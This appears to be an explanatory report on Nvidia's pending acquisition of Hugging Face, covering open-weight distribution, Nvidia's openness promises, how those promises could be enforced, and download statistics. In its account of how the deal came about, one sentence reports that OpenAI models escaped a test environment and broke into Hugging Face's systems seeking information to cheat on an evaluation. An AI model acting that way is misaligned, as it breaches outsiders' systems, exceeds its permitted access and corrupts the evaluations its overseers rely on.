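# Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face: what it means for the distribution and governance of open-weight models

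## Open-weight models, Hugging Face and the pending sale

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and other people download them, mostly for free. Three French entrepreneurs founded the company in New York in 2016 (Taha, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, 2026). On September 3, 2026, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

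As of early December 2026, the sale still needs regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. Until then Nvidia does not control the site, so every claim about the effects of its ownership is a prediction.

### What publishing a model's weights involves

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. When a user types something, a program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a score for each fragment of text that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The weights start out random, and training adjusts billions of them repeatedly until the scores are good. What the model has learned is in the weights, and the program that runs them is short and generic by comparison.

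The result is an ordinary file. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits easily on a laptop. The largest models are many times bigger and need several data-center chips to run. Whoever has the file can run the model without asking its maker. They can also make modified versions, called derivatives, by training the model further on their own examples, merging it with another model, or compressing it to fit cheaper hardware.

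Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell their models as a service. The weights stay on machines the company controls, and customers send text in and get text back. The company can therefore watch for misuse, patch the model, retire it, or cut off a customer. A company that publishes weights gives up all of these abilities for the published model.

A publisher cannot recall model weights once others have downloaded them. Deleting the files from a website stops new downloads from that page, but it does not remove copies on other people's drives, derivatives, or mirrors hosted on other servers. Anyone with a surviving copy can distribute the model again. A license may give the publisher grounds to sue a user who breaks its terms, if the publisher can find that user, but the file will still work. The weights are a plain table of numbers and contain no code that could disable them or report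 their use.

Whoever owns a download site can make a model easy or hard to find and download, but can't delete the copies people have already made.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever else its maker has released. The term is often used as a synonym for "open-source", but it shouldn't be. Open-source software comes with the code its programmers wrote, so anyone can read it, change it and rebuild the program. A model's weights are produced by training, so rebuilding the model would take the training data, the training code and a great deal of computing power, and many publishers keep the data and code to themselves. Some also attach licenses that forbid certain uses, which an open-source license cannot do. Press coverage of the sale mostly calls all these models "open-source".

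### What Hugging Face offers, and who pays for it

The site and its storage service are together called the Hub. Its basic unit is the repository, one publisher's page and folder for a single model or dataset. A model's repository typically holds the weights, some settings files, a description and a license. Most repositories are open to any visitor, but some hold gated models, which users can download only after accepting terms or getting the publisher's approval.

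The Hub has separate repositories for datasets, the collections of text, images or other material that people use to train and test models. It also hosts applications, small web programs that let visitors try a model in the browser. People who want a model's output without running it themselves can use hosted inference. Inference means running a trained model, and an inference provider is a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to the output. Users can therefore also get an open-weight model as a service, and any number of companies can offer that service, which is not the case for a closed model.

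Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a free software library that developers use to load and run models. Eric Hartford, who made the open-weight model Dolphin, described the library to Forlini as the gatekeeper for model releases (*Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, 2026). If Transformers supports a new model, many developers can try it straight away.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), announced the purchase in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. He wrote that the Hub has more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators, who share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that more than 200,000 companies use it. These figures come from a party to the deal, and they measure membership and storage, not how many of the models are used or how many members return in a given month.

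The counts of users and companies don't measure paying customers. Hugging Face has revenue of roughly $150 million a year and has said it is close to profitability, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*. Spread over 18 million users, that revenue is about $8 per user per year. Even if all of it came from the 200,000 companies, it would average $750 per company per year, less than many firms spend on one employee's software.

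Hugging Face makes most of its money from cloud services for teams that build AI, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). A business can pay for a private version of the Hub, where its staff share models that outsiders can't see, or pay Hugging Face to run models on managed machines. Its sidelines include a robotic duck on rollerblades, which the company introduced in late August, selling more than $5 million worth in five days. The free public site attracts most of the users, and a small share of them pay for services. People who publish models there earn nothing from downloads, which bothers Hartford, who told Forlini he would be rich if he got a dollar for each one.

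The $12.93 billion price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue. Estrada (2026) concluded in *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision* that Nvidia is buying a position at the center of open-weight AI far more than it is buying a business. Nolan explained the commercial logic. People who download a model usually run it on an Nvidia accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations. Several of Nvidia's biggest customers, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, are developing their own accelerators. As more work moves to open-weight models, Nvidia depends less on those customers. Nolan also thought that Hugging Face could use spare cloud capacity from the computing deals that Nvidia has guaranteed.

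Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, suggested another motive to SiliconANGLE, which is access to usage data. The Hub's owner can see which models and datasets are gaining users weeks before the technology press notices, and a chipmaker could use that to plan its next designs. Outsiders have inferred all of these motives. In the announcement, Huang cited better infrastructure and wider access.

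### How the deal came about

Nvidia was already a shareholder through Hugging Face's 2023 funding round, which raised $235 million at a $4.5 billion valuation. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, its competitors in chips, also invested in that round. If the sale closes, part of Nvidia's money will go to these rivals, and they will lose their stake in a platform that their customers use.

According to the Financial Times, Hugging Face turned down a further $500 million from Nvidia. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for $12.9bn* dates the refusal to late 2025 and puts the valuation at $7 billion, which would have made the stake about 7 percent. The founders reportedly refused because the deal would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder and they wanted to keep the platform independent. When reporters asked about the offer in September 2026, co-founder and CEO Clément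 Delangue neither confirmed nor denied it, saying that press reports on the company's fundraising can be far from reality.

If the report is right, the founders went from refusing Nvidia a 7 percent stake to selling it the whole company in under a year. Delangue said that "the planets aligned" over the summer and that he grew convinced Nvidia would be a good home, but he gave little more detail. That summer, he and Huang both signed an open letter, with more than twenty other companies, that urged the US government to support open models instead of restricting them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Forlini guessed that the publicity helped to draw a big offer. It is also a guess, but the break-in may equally have shown Hugging Face, with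 $150 million in revenue, how much it costs to defend a site of this size.

Huang wrote that Delangue approached him: "Clem came to me as he considered the next chapter of Hugging Face". Both men have a reason to prefer this version, because a founder who seeks out a buyer looks less like the target of a takeover. But it fits with Delangue's remark about the summer and with a CNBC report, relayed by SiliconANGLE, that talks had begun only a few weeks before the announcement. Salesforce, which led the 2023 round through its venture arm, reportedly also wanted to buy the company.

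Business Insider first reported takeover interest in late August, and The Information reported on August 26 that the two sides had a deal. The formal agreement seems to date from September 2, because that date is in the filename of Nvidia's 8-K, and these filenames conventionally give the date of the event being reported. US-listed companies must file an 8-K with the securities regulator soon after an important event. Nvidia filed this one on the morning of September 3, minutes after Huang's post went up.

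Huang gave the price as $12,930,300,000, which is 100,000 times the Unicode number of the hugging-face emoji (129,303). Presumably someone chose the figure to match, so it shouldn't be read as a precise valuation.

Nvidia would pay Hugging Face's shareholders about $11.9 billion in cash and give employees up to $1 billion in equity as an incentive to stay, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of the 8-K. The retention money is a sizable share of the price, which makes sense for a business whose value depends on a community's trust and on the few people who run it. Delangue has said that he, his co-founders and the whole team will move to Nvidia and keep running Hugging Face as a neutral platform.

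### Where the sale stands

Closing requires regulatory approvals and customary conditions. In most mergers, those conditions are that no court has blocked the deal and that both companies have kept to the contract. Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids a buyer from taking control of a company before getting the required clearance, so for now Hugging Face sets its own rules. Nvidia is one of its investors and, by Huang's count, the largest contributor of models and data to the Hub.

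Nvidia, the buyer, announced on November 12 that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive while the board began searching for a successor. The announcement gave no reason for the resignation. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) attributed it to mounting pressure over his private life. After press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, the board also set up a committee of independent directors to investigate.

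On November 17 the board ruled out Huang's return, but six days later it voted unanimously to bring him back, according to Stanciuc's *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026). Nvidia dated the reinstatement November 23, again with immediate effect. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that he resumed the role on December 1, but EconoTimes is a minor outlet and Nvidia's own date is more reliable. The board said input from senior US officials had made it confident that Huang posed no national security risk. The investigation continues. Nvidia has also formed a board committee on national security and export controls, and is looking for its first chief compliance officer.

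The turmoil at Nvidia may have very little legal effect on the Hugging Face sale, because the company signed the agreement and a change of chief executive does not by itself undo a contract. Delangue has said that it did not derail the plan, and EconoTimes reported on December 4 that the sale was still on course for the first half of 2027, subject to clearance. But Huang had promised developers in his own name that the Hub would stay open to everyone, and the eleven days he spent without a job at Nvidia showed that a personal promise may not last.

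President Trump publicly approved of the reinstatement on the day it happened, but his Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). His praise for a chief executive does not mean the government will clear the merger.

### What Nvidia would get to decide

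Nvidia would acquire a modest cloud business and the power to set the Hub's rules, including who may publish models, who may download them and which models are removed. Chinese labs such as Moonshot publish some of the strongest open-weight models, which worries officials in Washington, and in its 8-K Nvidia added a warning to investors that governments could restrict open models and so hurt the platform. A site can also host a model but block some users or countries from downloading it. Decisions to remove a model have to be made early, because deleting it achieves little once copies have spread.

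Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) says the thing to watch is whether Nvidia would steer developers toward its own products. Huang has promised that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use the Hub, but Nvidia could still give better placement to its own models, of which the site hosts more than 500. Hartford worries about the Transformers library. He thinks it already favors Nvidia unintentionally, because nearly everyone uses Nvidia chips, and that the ordinary incentives of ownership would add a motive to favor it.

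It is unclear whether the sale would make open-weight models spread faster. Delangue wants Hugging Face to grow from 18 million users to 100 million in the next few years and believes Nvidia's backing improves the odds. Forlini thought the deal might also persuade hesitant businesses to try open models. Even if both are right about the growth, the sale may not be its cause, since developers and companies were already turning to open models because they tend to be cheaper.

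## What Nvidia has promised in writing, and what the promises leave out

On the day it announced the deal, Nvidia tried to settle the worry about favoritism with promises in its 8-K and in Huang's post on its blog.

According to Artificial Studio's *Nvidia bought Hugging Face and promised not to touch it. In writing* (2026), Nvidia says in the 8-K that it has committed to keeping the platform open, consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices. People could still upload and download whatever models and datasets they like, and the Hub would keep supporting "other silicon vendors" (chipmakers). Artificial Studio, which sells AI image and video tools, is paraphrasing the filing, so the exact words shouldn't carry much weight. But its account matches secwatch.observer's shorter summary and *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) from Inside the Suits, a site that tracks business leaders' public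 promises. Inside the Suits adds that Nvidia named no rival chipmaker in the filing.

Huang wrote in his post that developers would choose their own models, software frameworks, clouds, inference providers and chips, and that Hugging Face would keep supporting open models "from every model builder". His most important promise, according to *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a commentary by the Italian software firm noze, was that developers would not need Nvidia's chips to build on the Hub or to deploy models through it.

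| Promise | In the 8-K? | In the blog post? | What would clearly break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform stays open | Yes, in line with existing practices | Yes, "for the entire AI ecosystem" | Closing the Hub to the general public |
| People upload and download what they choose | Yes | Partly: support for every builder's open models | Refusing a lab's models because it competes with Nvidia |
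| Other makers' chips stay supported | Yes | Yes | Dropping support for AMD chips |
| Nvidia chips are not required | No | Yes | Offering a feature only to people who use Nvidia chips |
| Users choose their cloud and inference provider | Not reported | Yes | Removing rival providers from the Hub |

Nvidia published the promise about its chips on its corporate blog, although Inside the Suits treats it as Huang's alone. Huang also posted it on his own X account.

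These promises are fairly easy to keep. Nvidia could leave every AMD option in place, make its own chips the easiest to use, and still truthfully say that nobody has to use them. "Support" also doesn't mean equal support. Some press coverage has overstated the promises. EconoTimes reported that the Hub would not prioritize Nvidia hardware over competing chips, which is more than Huang wrote. Delangue has said the platform would stay "independent", but neither that word nor "neutral" appears in Huang's post.

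### Whether the promises are part of the contract

secwatch.observer lists Nvidia's 8-K on the Hugging Face purchase under Item 8.01, "Other Events", which companies use for news they choose to report. That item did not require Nvidia to describe the merger agreement. A company that signs a major contract outside its ordinary business has to report it under Item 1.01 and summarize the main terms. Nvidia probably judged that the $12.9 billion purchase was too small, for a company of its size, to count as a major contract. The filing has exhibits, but none of the accounts of it mentions a merger agreement among them.

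The agreement may or may not include a clause about openness. Artificial Studio says Nvidia "has committed" to keeping the platform open, which could refer to something Hugging Face's founders negotiated. Delangue has also spoken of Nvidia's commitment to keep the Hub "compute agnostic", or not tied to one make of chip. But both could just be describing the public announcement. Until someone publishes a clause, it is safer to treat the promises as statements of intent.

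Huang put no end date on any of these promises, and nobody has reported one in the 8-K. An undated promise is usually worth less than one that expires, because nobody can say how long the company has to keep it. Nvidia itself received a firmer promise in 2023, when Microsoft was trying to buy the games publisher Activision Blizzard. Microsoft signed a ten-year agreement to put its games on Nvidia's streaming service, and Nvidia then backed the takeover. That agreement also named its beneficiary, which the promises about Hugging Face don't do.

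### Who could enforce them

If the merger agreement does have an openness clause, it would be hard to enforce. Nvidia would own Hugging Face after closing, so it would control both parties to the contract. Merger contracts often let a representative of the former shareholders enforce certain terms, but these are mostly about payment. Shareholders who had been paid in cash would also struggle to claim damages, because they would lose nothing if the Hub later favored Nvidia's chips.

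AMD, Intel and Qualcomm are the exception, because they are both sellers and competitors. Each would have a strong reason to enforce a right to sue over the Hub's treatment of its chips, but there is no sign that any of them negotiated one.

Nvidia's shareholders can instead sue the company in the United States over a false statement if it misled them about something important and they lost money on their shares as a result. A promise about the future counts as false only if the company didn't mean it when it made it, which is very hard to prove. The law also protects "forward-looking statements" that companies publish with suitable warnings. Nvidia used that label in 2023 for its plan to offer DGX Cloud, its rented computing service, through Hugging Face.

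Favoring Nvidia's chips on the Hub might well raise Nvidia's profits, in which case its shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

Consumer protection law fits the blog post better, since Huang addressed part of it to "the millions of builders on Hugging Face". US law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, act against a company that deceives the public, which may include breaking a public promise. In 2014, when Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp, the agency warned both companies in a letter that breaking WhatsApp's privacy promises could count as deception. But only the FTC can bring a case under that law, and it would have to show that Nvidia had broken its promise. It could probably show this if the Hub banned AMD's chips. If AMD's chips only became less convenient to use, it might not be able to, because the phrase "open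 platform" is so vague.

A competition authority could refuse to approve the purchase unless Nvidia accepted binding conditions, and could then fine Nvidia or take it to court for breaking them. According to noze, authorities reviewing deals between companies at different stages of a supply chain typically ask for interoperability and non-discriminatory access. The latter would oblige Nvidia to treat rivals equally, which it has not promised to do. An authority could also define equal treatment, set how long the conditions last and appoint someone to check that Nvidia follows them. As of early December 2026, Nvidia is still waiting for clearance and no authority has announced such conditions.

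An ordinary user probably can't enforce these promises. The user has given Nvidia nothing in exchange for a blog post, so there is no contract between them. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract when someone reasonably relied on it and lost out, but they look for a definite promise and a real loss. A developer whose model has slipped down the search results would struggle to show either. The user does have a contract with Hugging Face, through its terms of service, but websites normally keep the right to change their terms. A business that pays for a private version of the Hub is better placed, because it can ask for the promises to be written into its contract before it renews.

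Nvidia could easily fix much of this by writing the promises into the Hub's terms of service and agreeing not to weaken them for ten years.

### What Nvidia has not promised

Huang promised that users would keep their choices. He didn't say how the Hub would present those choices, and many people use whatever is listed first or turned on by default.

The reported promises don't cover how the Hub ranks models in search results, although Nvidia has hundreds of its own models there. They also don't cover default settings, such as which chip sample code is written for. Huang said that users could pick their inference provider, but Nvidia has made no commitment about how the Hub's software would choose one for users who don't.

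The promises also leave out prices. Hosting files costs money, and Nvidia could cap free storage or charge for heavy downloading while keeping the Hub open to everyone who pays. That would hurt hobbyists and university groups more than large companies. Free limits could also become more generous, since Nvidia can afford to lose money on hosting far more easily than Hugging Face can.

The most serious omission may be that the promises, as reported, set no limit on what Nvidia's staff could learn from records of who downloads what. Chhabra's point to SiliconANGLE, that the Hub's owner sees early which models and datasets are catching on, applies to competitors' activity too. The Hub's users include customers of AMD and Intel, as well as companies that design their own chips to escape Nvidia's prices. Privacy law protects personal data, but a count of how often a company's engineers download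 models for AMD chips may not be personal data. Users could notice a change in the search results, but they would have no way to tell if Nvidia's sales team was reading a report on them.

Some of the promises are easier to check. noze suggests watching three technical details:

- whether Hugging Face's software can still fetch models from a mirror instead of the Hub;
- whether the Hub keeps the programming interface that existing software uses to talk to it;
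- whether model cards, the description pages in each repository, can still carry instructions for any company's chips.

Anyone can check whether Nvidia is keeping these promises, and a failure would be hard to explain away. But these checks would only detect the Hub closing, not favoring Nvidia while staying open.

### What "existing practices" would protect

Moderation is the hardest omission to interpret. Taken literally, a promise that people can upload and download models of their choosing would stop Hugging Face from removing anything. Nvidia can't mean that, because Hugging Face already removes some material and has to obey the law. The wording about existing practices presumably limits the promise to the degree of openness the Hub has now.

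How much the promises protect depends on what counts as a "practice". If it means the particular rules in force today, Nvidia has promised not to change them. That would reassure a publisher who fears new restrictions, but it would be a poor way to run the site. Moderators couldn't update the rules as models become more capable and people find new ways to misuse them, and Nvidia couldn't relax a rule that turned out to be too strict.

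Nvidia may instead have meant that it could loosen today's rules but not tighten them. Many developers would like to read the promise this way. But "consistent with" is weak wording for such a guarantee. The site has always banned some things, so a new ban on some hazardous type of model would be consistent with that history.

The promise most likely leaves moderation open to change. Hugging Face has set its own rules and revised them when it saw fit, so an owner who kept doing that would be following existing practice. Hugging Face can also rewrite its rules before the sale closes, and nobody has said whether "existing" means as of September 2026 or as of closing day. Huang wrote in his post that Nvidia could help improve the platform's "safety" and "model evaluation", so he seems to expect some changes in this area.

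This vagueness has an advantage for people who worry about dangerous models, because a promise strict enough to stop Nvidia from removing a competitor's model might also stop the Hub's moderators from removing a hazardous one. Nvidia could avoid this conflict by promising a fair process, with published reasons and a right of appeal, instead of fixed rules, but it has not done so. Its promises also can't override a government order, and the risk factor in the 8-K shows that its lawyers have considered this.

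### November, and what Delangue said

Nvidia temporarily lost the main author of its promises when Huang resigned in November. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described the commitment to openness as one he had made personally. According to Begeek's *Hugging Face au cœur des incertitudes autour de Nvidia* (2026), the change of leadership cast doubt on Nvidia's future commitments.

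The promises, like the sale agreement, were still the company's, and Inside the Suits found nothing in the resignation filing that altered them. Neither the filing nor the attached press release mentioned Hugging Face, though one sentence would have been enough to reassure developers. But companies keep resignation notices short and don't usually discuss pending purchases in them, so the omission is weak evidence that the company had changed its mind.

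It was also an easy test, because Nvidia did not yet own the Hub and had no chance to keep or break its promises. Inside the Suits tracks four promises, marks them all "not yet due", and schedules checks at closing and again a year later.

Delangue wrote on X that it was a really sad day and that Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI, harder than ever, because it was too important to slow down. In the passage that Le Monde Informatique quotes, he said what Hugging Face would do, but not that Nvidia's remaining leaders had renewed the promises. EconoTimes only paraphrased his remark in early December that the deal was still on track. It also reported that the Hub would remain independent, but didn't make clear who had given that assurance.

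Delangue may well mean all of it, but after the deal closes he would work for Nvidia, which could overrule or replace him. Up to $1 billion in Nvidia equity would give his staff a reason to stay even if they came to dislike Nvidia's decisions. Zeus Kerravala, an industry analyst writing in SiliconANGLE, asked whether the Hugging Face team would keep independent decision rights over the Hub's policy. That question matters more than whether the team would stay, and Huang's post contains no commitment on it.

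### Whether users could leave

Kerravala thinks self-interest would constrain Nvidia more than any promise. He argues that Nvidia is paying for trust and reach, and would lose both as soon as the platform started to favor Nvidia. The company also can't expand the platform from 18 million users to 100 million by supporting fewer kinds of hardware.

This argument is persuasive for obvious moves such as blocking models built for AMD chips, which developers would notice within hours and which would make many of them furious. It is weaker for small changes to defaults or rankings, because few people notice them and they have innocent explanations. Nvidia could also survive the loss. Colette Kress told investors in August that Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into AI labs and that this was "a small fraction" of its expected free cash flow, according to Fortune (2026). The price of Hugging Face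 is about a quarter of that investment.

The threat to leave also depends on having somewhere to go. Delangue replies that Hugging Face's code is open source, so anyone who dislikes Nvidia's decisions can fork it, or copy it and develop the copy separately.

This is a good answer for software libraries. Hugging Face publishes Transformers under a license that it cannot revoke for versions already released. If Nvidia neglected the library's support for other companies' chips, AMD or Intel could pay engineers to maintain a fork, and both have the money and a reason to do it. The threat of a fork might be enough to keep Nvidia supporting those chips.

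Forking the code is a much weaker answer for the Hub, because a fork comes with none of the Hub's 3 million models. As noze points out, Hugging Face's download software uses the Hub's address by default, and a user can point it to another address by changing one setting. But whoever ran the new site would have to copy the models there and pay to store and send them.

A copy of a model's weights leaves out other useful information and files. noze gives the example of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Its model card lists recommended settings and explains how to run it on Huawei's Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's. Someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get this information, or the compressed versions that other people have made for cheaper hardware, which are in separate repositories. Nvidia would therefore control some of the pages that help people run a model on a rival's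 chips.

A new site would also start with few users and few models, and it would need each to attract the other. Artificial Studio reports that several analysts expect AMD, Intel and the big cloud companies to fund alternative hubs. Those companies could afford the storage, but they would still have to persuade millions of developers to leave a site that was working well. If Nvidia favored itself only a little, most of those developers would probably stay.

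## How much open-weight distribution depends on Hugging Face

Many developers' programs download models automatically, using free Hugging Face software that contacts the Hub unless someone configures it to use another source. How hard it would be to leave the Hub depends partly on this software and partly on what people have built up on the site.

### How a program downloads a model

Suppose a developer writes one line of code to load a model, giving only the publisher's name and the model's name. A library called huggingface_hub does the rest, as Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains:

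1. The library builds a web address from the Hub's own address, the two names, a file name and a version. Unless the developer has picked a version, it uses the latest.
2. It sends a request to that address. If the developer has logged in, the request includes an access token, which works like a password.
3. The Hub checks whether this user may have the file, which matters mainly for gated models.
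4. The Hub sends back a list of the pieces that make up the file, with temporary links to them. The library downloads the pieces and joins them together.
5. The library saves the file in a folder on the developer's machine, called the cache, and the program loads the weights from there.

The next time the program runs, the library still contacts the Hub to check for a newer version of the cached weights, according to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*. If the Hub doesn't respond within ten seconds, the library uses the cached copy. A developer can also set the library never to contact the Hub. An outage or the removal of a model would therefore hardly affect a machine that already has the files. But it would prevent new machines from downloading them, including the rented cloud servers that companies often start with empty disks.

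These checks also give the Hub's owner more information than downloads alone would. For example, Nvidia could see that a company that downloaded a model in March was still loading it every morning in June, unless the company worked offline or from its own mirror.

The library's dependence on the Hub's address is easy to undo. The default address is set in a single line of code, and HF_ENDPOINT, the variable noze pointed out, overrides it. An older edition of Hugging Face's *Environment variables* explained HF_ENDPOINT, but a newer edition leaves it out, so developers who need it may have to learn about it elsewhere. Some other companies' programs offer a similar choice. Xinference's *Environments Variables* describes a tool for running models that uses Hugging Face by default, but one setting switches it to ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site.

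A replacement server would have to answer the library's requests in a format it can read. A competent team could build one, because the library is open source and Hugging Face publishes the Hub's API specification. Developers in China, where the government blocks the Hub, already use the HF_ENDPOINT setting to reach a volunteer-run mirror.

### The software that runs the models

A model's weights can't be used without code that describes how its layers fit together, called a model definition. Hugging Face's Transformers library holds the definitions for most well-known open-weight models, and other programs increasingly get theirs from it. Hugging Face called Transformers the "source of truth" for model definitions in *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), its February announcement that the team behind those two projects was joining the company.

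llama.cpp runs compressed models on ordinary computers, including many with no Nvidia chip, and uses the ggml library for its arithmetic. Hugging Face promised that Georgi Gerganov, who created both, and his team would keep full control over the technical direction. Hugging Face also wants people to be able to move a new model from Transformers to llama.cpp with almost a single click, which Willison (2026) thought could make new models work on home computers from the day of release. If the sale closes, Nvidia would employ the people who maintain one of the main ways of running a model without its chips. Nvidia has made no public promise about Gerganov's autonomy.

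Hugging Face also maintains Optimum, a family of adapters that make Transformers run well on particular chips, such as Intel's processors, AMD's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. They need constant work because each new model or chip can break them. An owner could weaken them through neglect. If it moved two engineers to another project, the AMD version would be slow and full of bugs a year later.

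Control of this software would matter even if the files were hosted elsewhere. If AMD opened a perfect copy of the Hub, its users would still load the weights with Transformers, whose maintainers would work for Nvidia. Those maintainers decide which new models to support first and which chips to test before each release. AMD could legally fork Transformers, but it would then have to add every important new model itself, often within days of release, or wait to copy the work of Nvidia's staff.

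The download library has spread even further. Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025) counts over 200,000 projects on GitHub that depend on it, including Nvidia's own NeMo toolkit. Most outside developers added it without Hugging Face's involvement. In principle, changing the library's default address would redirect most of these projects with the next update, but Hugging Face decides what goes into that update.

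### How concentrated downloads are

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) used the best data on what people download, Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at the company. The team counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models were fewer than half of those on the Hub but accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads.

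The 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks accounted for 49.6 percent of downloads. Hugging Face (2026) later gave the same percentage for the top 200 models alone, which looks like a mistake. Anyone who relied on the later claim to plan a mirror would copy far too few models.

Downloads were more concentrated among publishers than among individual models. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the ten leading publishers had 53 percent of downloads, while the ten leading models had about 13 percent. The publishers' shares still score only about 0.05 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of all market shares, so that a monopoly scores 1. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market counts as highly concentrated above 0.18.

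LM Studio Community was the leading publisher, with 16.4 percent of downloads. It compresses other people's models to run in LM Studio, an application for personal computers, and trains none of its own. Together with two similar groups, it had more than 22 percent. A lab that moved its models to another site would leave these versions behind, because other people publish them.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped how 1.86 million models descend from one another, using public data that included uploaders' labels of which model they started from. The map is only as complete as those labels, but it was the largest of its kind when it came out; an earlier one covered 1.1 million models. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives across several generations, many by outside developers. Laufer and colleagues also found that licenses tend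 to become more permissive from one generation to the next, sometimes in conflict with the original terms, so a company that copied the whole Hub would also copy those legal problems.

Most other researchers use the Hub's public download totals, which are far more concentrated. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) reports that 50 publishers account for 80 percent of all downloads and 1,000 models account for 78 percent. Hugging Face analyzed the Hub again in August 2026, when it had 2.96 million public models. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5 percent of repositories had 99.2 percent of the downloads.

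The most popular models are mostly small, and few people outside the field have heard of them. One model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 9.1 percent of downloads among the top 3,000 models in a July 2026 snapshot from Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. The model turns sentences into lists of numbers that search software can compare. According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. The large models that worry governments therefore make up a tiny share of the Hub's counted downloads.

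Lambert and Brand (2026) looked only at language models in *The ATOM Report*. They tracked about 1,500 prominent ones and found that Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about 46 percent of the total for American, Chinese and European models. Qwen's share alone would add 0.21 to the index, enough to call that market highly concentrated.

All of these studies measure who is ahead on the Hub, but not how much open-weight distribution goes through it, because people who get their models elsewhere don't appear in the Hub's records.

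*NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* (Patience, 2026) reports survey data showing that 27 to 29 percent of companies building their own AI applications get models through a hub or marketplace, while 47 percent go directly to the developer. About 14 percent use Hugging Face as a development platform. These figures are only a rough guide and may understate dependence on Hugging Face for open-weight models. The survey also covers closed models, which many of the 47 percent are presumably paying for, and others in that group may be downloading from a developer's official page on Hugging Face.

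### Why download counts mislead

Hugging Face counts a download whenever its servers receive a request for certain files, usually a small settings file, according to its *Models Download Stats*. This includes requests that only check a file's details and transfer nothing. A program that restarts every morning and checks its cached model can therefore add one download a day to the count.

Automated testing adds many more downloads. Programmers often test their code on a fresh machine after every change, and the machine may download a model each time. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a small, outdated model. The tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, download it automatically. Some publishers also download their own models repeatedly to look popular, according to AI World.

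Repeat requests seem to make up around 95 percent of the Hub's public download count. That count had reached 45.4 billion by October 2025, while Longpre and colleagues, counting each user once a day, found 2.2 billion downloads up to August. Their total ends a few weeks earlier and excludes the least popular models, but neither difference affects the estimate much.

The counts also miss a lot of use. A company can download a model once, copy it to a thousand machines and serve millions of customers, and the Hub will record one download. The Hub may also miss downloads by custom software that fetches only the weights, because it counts requests for a different file. Downloads from ModelScope and other sites don't appear either. The public figures probably overstate the use of small models in automated systems and understate the use of large models that companies copy once.

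Lambert and Brand know about these problems but argue that the main trends hold because other measures of use show the same trends. That is plausible for broad shifts between countries, but less so for rankings of publishers. In their figures Qwen is far ahead of DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, but Longpre and colleagues gave DeepSeek about twice Qwen's share of downloads in the year to August 2025. The two studies cover different periods and models, so the counting method may not explain the whole difference.

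The creation dates listed on the Hub make some models look newer than they are. Laufer and colleagues found that the Hub only began recording these dates in March 2022 and gave every older model that date. The AI Wire reports that thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, but some of those are probably older.

Hugging Face could improve its download figures fairly easily. For datasets, it already counts everything fetched by one IP address within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*.

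### Where else people can get models

Several other services distribute open-weight models, but each covers only part of what the Hub does.

| Alternative | Size | Who can download | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | More than 70,000 models by mid-2025 | Anyone | A large audience outside China |
| Ollama | A few hundred model families | Anyone | Datasets and most specialist models |
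| Kaggle | Thousands of models | Anyone, sometimes after logging in | Most of the Hub's derivatives |
| GitHub | A huge site for code, with few weights | Anyone | Room for large files: 2 GB each in a software release |
| Cloud catalogues | Hundreds to thousands of models | Mostly paying customers | Free downloads and hobbyists' models |
| Publishers' own servers | One publisher's models each | Whoever the publisher allows | A common search page and outsiders' derivatives |
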